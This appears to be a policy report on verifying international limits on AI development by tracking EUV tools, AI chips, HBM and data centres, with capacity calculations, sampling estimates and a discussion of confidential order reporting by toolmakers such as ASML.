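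*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty with the strictest rules for chipmaking tools. The treaty's staff would monitor AI chips from the fabrication of processors and HBM, through testing and packaging, to installation in a declared data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year.

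Under the proposed treaty, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but they would need the council's unanimous agreement to sell the tools that make them. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's notes on this part of the treaty, explains that AI chips last only a few years, while the tools can keep making them for much longer. A country could join the treaty, buy the tools for a chip industry and then leave.

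The draft acknowledges that inspectors may find it hard to judge what a chip can do from its appearance. The notes say this may be easier with today's AI chips, because they have unusually large amounts of HBM. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals of this kind. Six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would control exports of fab equipment. Their comparison has no separate category for tracking equipment after delivery. They consider secret fabs for leading AI chips infeasible today, but expect them to become feasible if dangerous AI needs less compute. Tracking delivered equipment would then help more.

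### An accounting check

Suppose a country declares that it has ten EUV tools and made one million AI chips last year, and that its other wafers became phone and PC processors. On Patel's figures, each tool makes about 591,000 passes a year and a 3-nanometre wafer needs 20. The country could therefore process at most

10 × 591,000 ÷ 20 ≈ 296,000 wafers a year

Suppose also that a wafer holds 30 chips, 70% of them work and 95% of those survive packaging. Each wafer then gives about 20 finished chips, and the country could make at most 5.9 million. Making the declared one million chips would take about 50,000 wafers, or 17% of the total. The declared figure is plausible, but so is any other up to 5.9 million.

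The table shows how many million AI chips the country could make at different yields and AI shares.

| Share of wafers used for AI chips | 50% yield | 70% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 4.2 | 5.9 | 7.6 |

Yield changes the result by a factor of 1.8, and AI share by a factor of ten. Tool speed is also uncertain, and every figure would be 53% higher if the machines processed 115 wafers an hour instead of Patel's 75.

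A country could exploit this uncertainty. If it claimed a yield of 50% when the true figure was 90%, the 70,000 wafers it declared for AI would produce 1.8 million chips, not the one million implied by the claimed yield, even though its tool and wafer counts were correct. It could also divert 5% of its wafers from phone processors to AI and gain about 295,000 chips, enough to fill almost three data centres of 100,000 chips each.

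The bound is just as loose worldwide. If fabs had about 250 EUV tools in 2025, the same calculation gives a maximum of 147 million AI chips. The four big American designers sold 7.1 million in the first nine months, a rate of about 9.5 million a year.

The check can therefore catch only gross cheating. If inspectors found more chips than the tools could have made, the country would have to say whether the excess came from undeclared tools, old stocks or imported parts.

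The check cannot rely on EUV alone. China has no EUV tools, so the calculation gives a maximum of zero, yet Huawei sells AI chips. A bound based on DUV machines would be far too high. If 50 immersion machines each made 150 exposures an hour for 90% of the year, and each wafer needed 110 exposures, they could process about 540,000 wafers, 43 times as many as Huawei would have needed for 200,000 chips in 2025. There is also no reliable output figure to compare with the bound, since Epoch AI takes its estimates of Huawei's volumes from outside analysts.

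Counting HBM gives a tighter bound because AI chips use nearly all of it. If a country has eight million HBM stacks and each chip needs eight, it can make at most a million chips, however many wafers it processes. If it designed a chip that needed only six, the maximum would rise to about 1.3 million. But inspectors would have to count the stacks themselves, which would give much less warning than tracking orders for the tools that make them.

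### What orders miss after delivery

The country in the example could raise its AI output from one million chips a year to 5.9 million without ordering another tool if it used all its wafers for AI and had enough HBM and packaging. A government that tracked only tool orders would not detect the increase. It would also miss upgrades to installed tools unless the toolmaker had to report them.

Sales records show which building a machine went to, but not which chips it helps to make. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs connected by an overhead track that moves wafers between them automatically. One fab faces American restrictions on tool sales, but the other can import tools for older chips. If the two work as a single fab, as SemiAnalysis believes, counting only the tools in the restricted building would understate how many advanced chips it can make.

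Even perfect equipment records would not show who uses the chips. Most AI developers rent computing power, so regulators would need customer information from cloud companies. Inspectors would need other methods to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines several, including records stored on the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and rerunning part of a declared computation.

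### Tracking chips or data centres instead

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments should mainly track chips. Chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and fewer than 20 fabs make the ones that matter. Data centres are a less precise target because most of their electricity goes to work other than AI. Some also contain military or intelligence systems that governments would not open to inspectors.

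Data centres are also easier to hide than they seem. A government could spread a training run across many sites with 5,000 H100s each. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site of this size would need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. One image classifier detected every site above that size in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

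Public data on AI data centres are far from complete. Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that its dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Ownership is easier to establish than location, since Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

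Inspectors would not have to examine every registered chip. Baker estimates how many they would need to check for a 90% chance of finding evidence of a violation. If N chips are on the register and k of them are missing or altered, the required random sample is about

sample = 2.3 × N ÷ k

To detect that 10,000 of 20.2 million registered chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 4,700. These checks would not detect ghost chips, which are not on the register.

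In a July 2025 plan, the White House suggested that exporters might have to use location-tracking features on advanced AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* (2025). The plan also called for new export controls on the components of chipmaking tools.

The main argument for tracking tools as well is that they give earlier notice. The table compares the three approaches.

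| | EUV tools | AI chips | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number to track | About 340 | About 20 million | Perhaps 335 to 1,325 above ten megawatts, many without AI chips |
| Notice before new compute is ready | One to more than four years from the order | A few months at most | Often eight months or more, during construction |
| What records show | How many wafers fabs can process | Who owns the computing power | Where large amounts of it are |
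| Main gap | How fabs use their wafers | Smuggled and unregistered chips | Small or disguised sites |

A year or more of notice would give governments time to negotiate or change export rules before the new capacity existed. It would not help with chips that companies already own, and those chips become more useful as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Tool records are therefore better for anticipating new supply and detecting a new chip industry than for checking whether a country is obeying limits on AI training.

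### Reporting orders in confidence

ASML no longer publishes its quarterly bookings, but it could still report its orders to a government in confidence. The most useful report would list the model, buyer, fab and delivery date of every firm order. Preparing it would take little work, since ASML sells few EUV machines.

Keeping the data secret would be a larger problem, because a list of orders would reveal chipmakers' expansion plans years in advance. Sastry and colleagues warn that similar reports about compute would attract commercial and foreign spies, and that staff who moved between the regulator and companies could take secrets with them.

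Publishing only totals would not fully protect the buyers. If a government published EUV orders for South Korea, Samsung could subtract its own and learn how many SK Hynix had placed. A yearly world total would reveal less, but it would also give outsiders much less early warning. Chipmakers might also fear that governments would use the reports to block sales or to send scarce machines to favoured companies. They could then rely on soft orders for longer, which would make the reports less complete.

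Governments already have some of this information. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's more advanced machines, so it learns who is buying them. However, a company might not apply for a licence until long after it has accepted the order.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the US House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, gives more detail about past sales. It divides toolmakers' Chinese sales by type of customer and includes figures for the first months of 2025. The committee found that state-owned companies provided most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and that ASML sold more than half of its immersion machines to China that year. The detail suggests that toolmakers supplied at least some of the data. They might hesitate to share more because the committee published its findings.

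A US executive order of October 2023 also required companies to report AI hardware directly, by disclosing the location and total computing power of large AI clusters they had or were acquiring. The order did not cover the tools that make chips, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Baker's proposed international agreement would have countries declare the machines they already have. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give earlier notice because toolmakers would need approval before selling a machine. Governments could start collecting order data without a treaty, since a Dutch law alone could cover every EUV order in the world. But the Netherlands would have little reason to pass such a law on its own, because a Dutch company and its customers would bear the cost while much of the benefit went to other governments.
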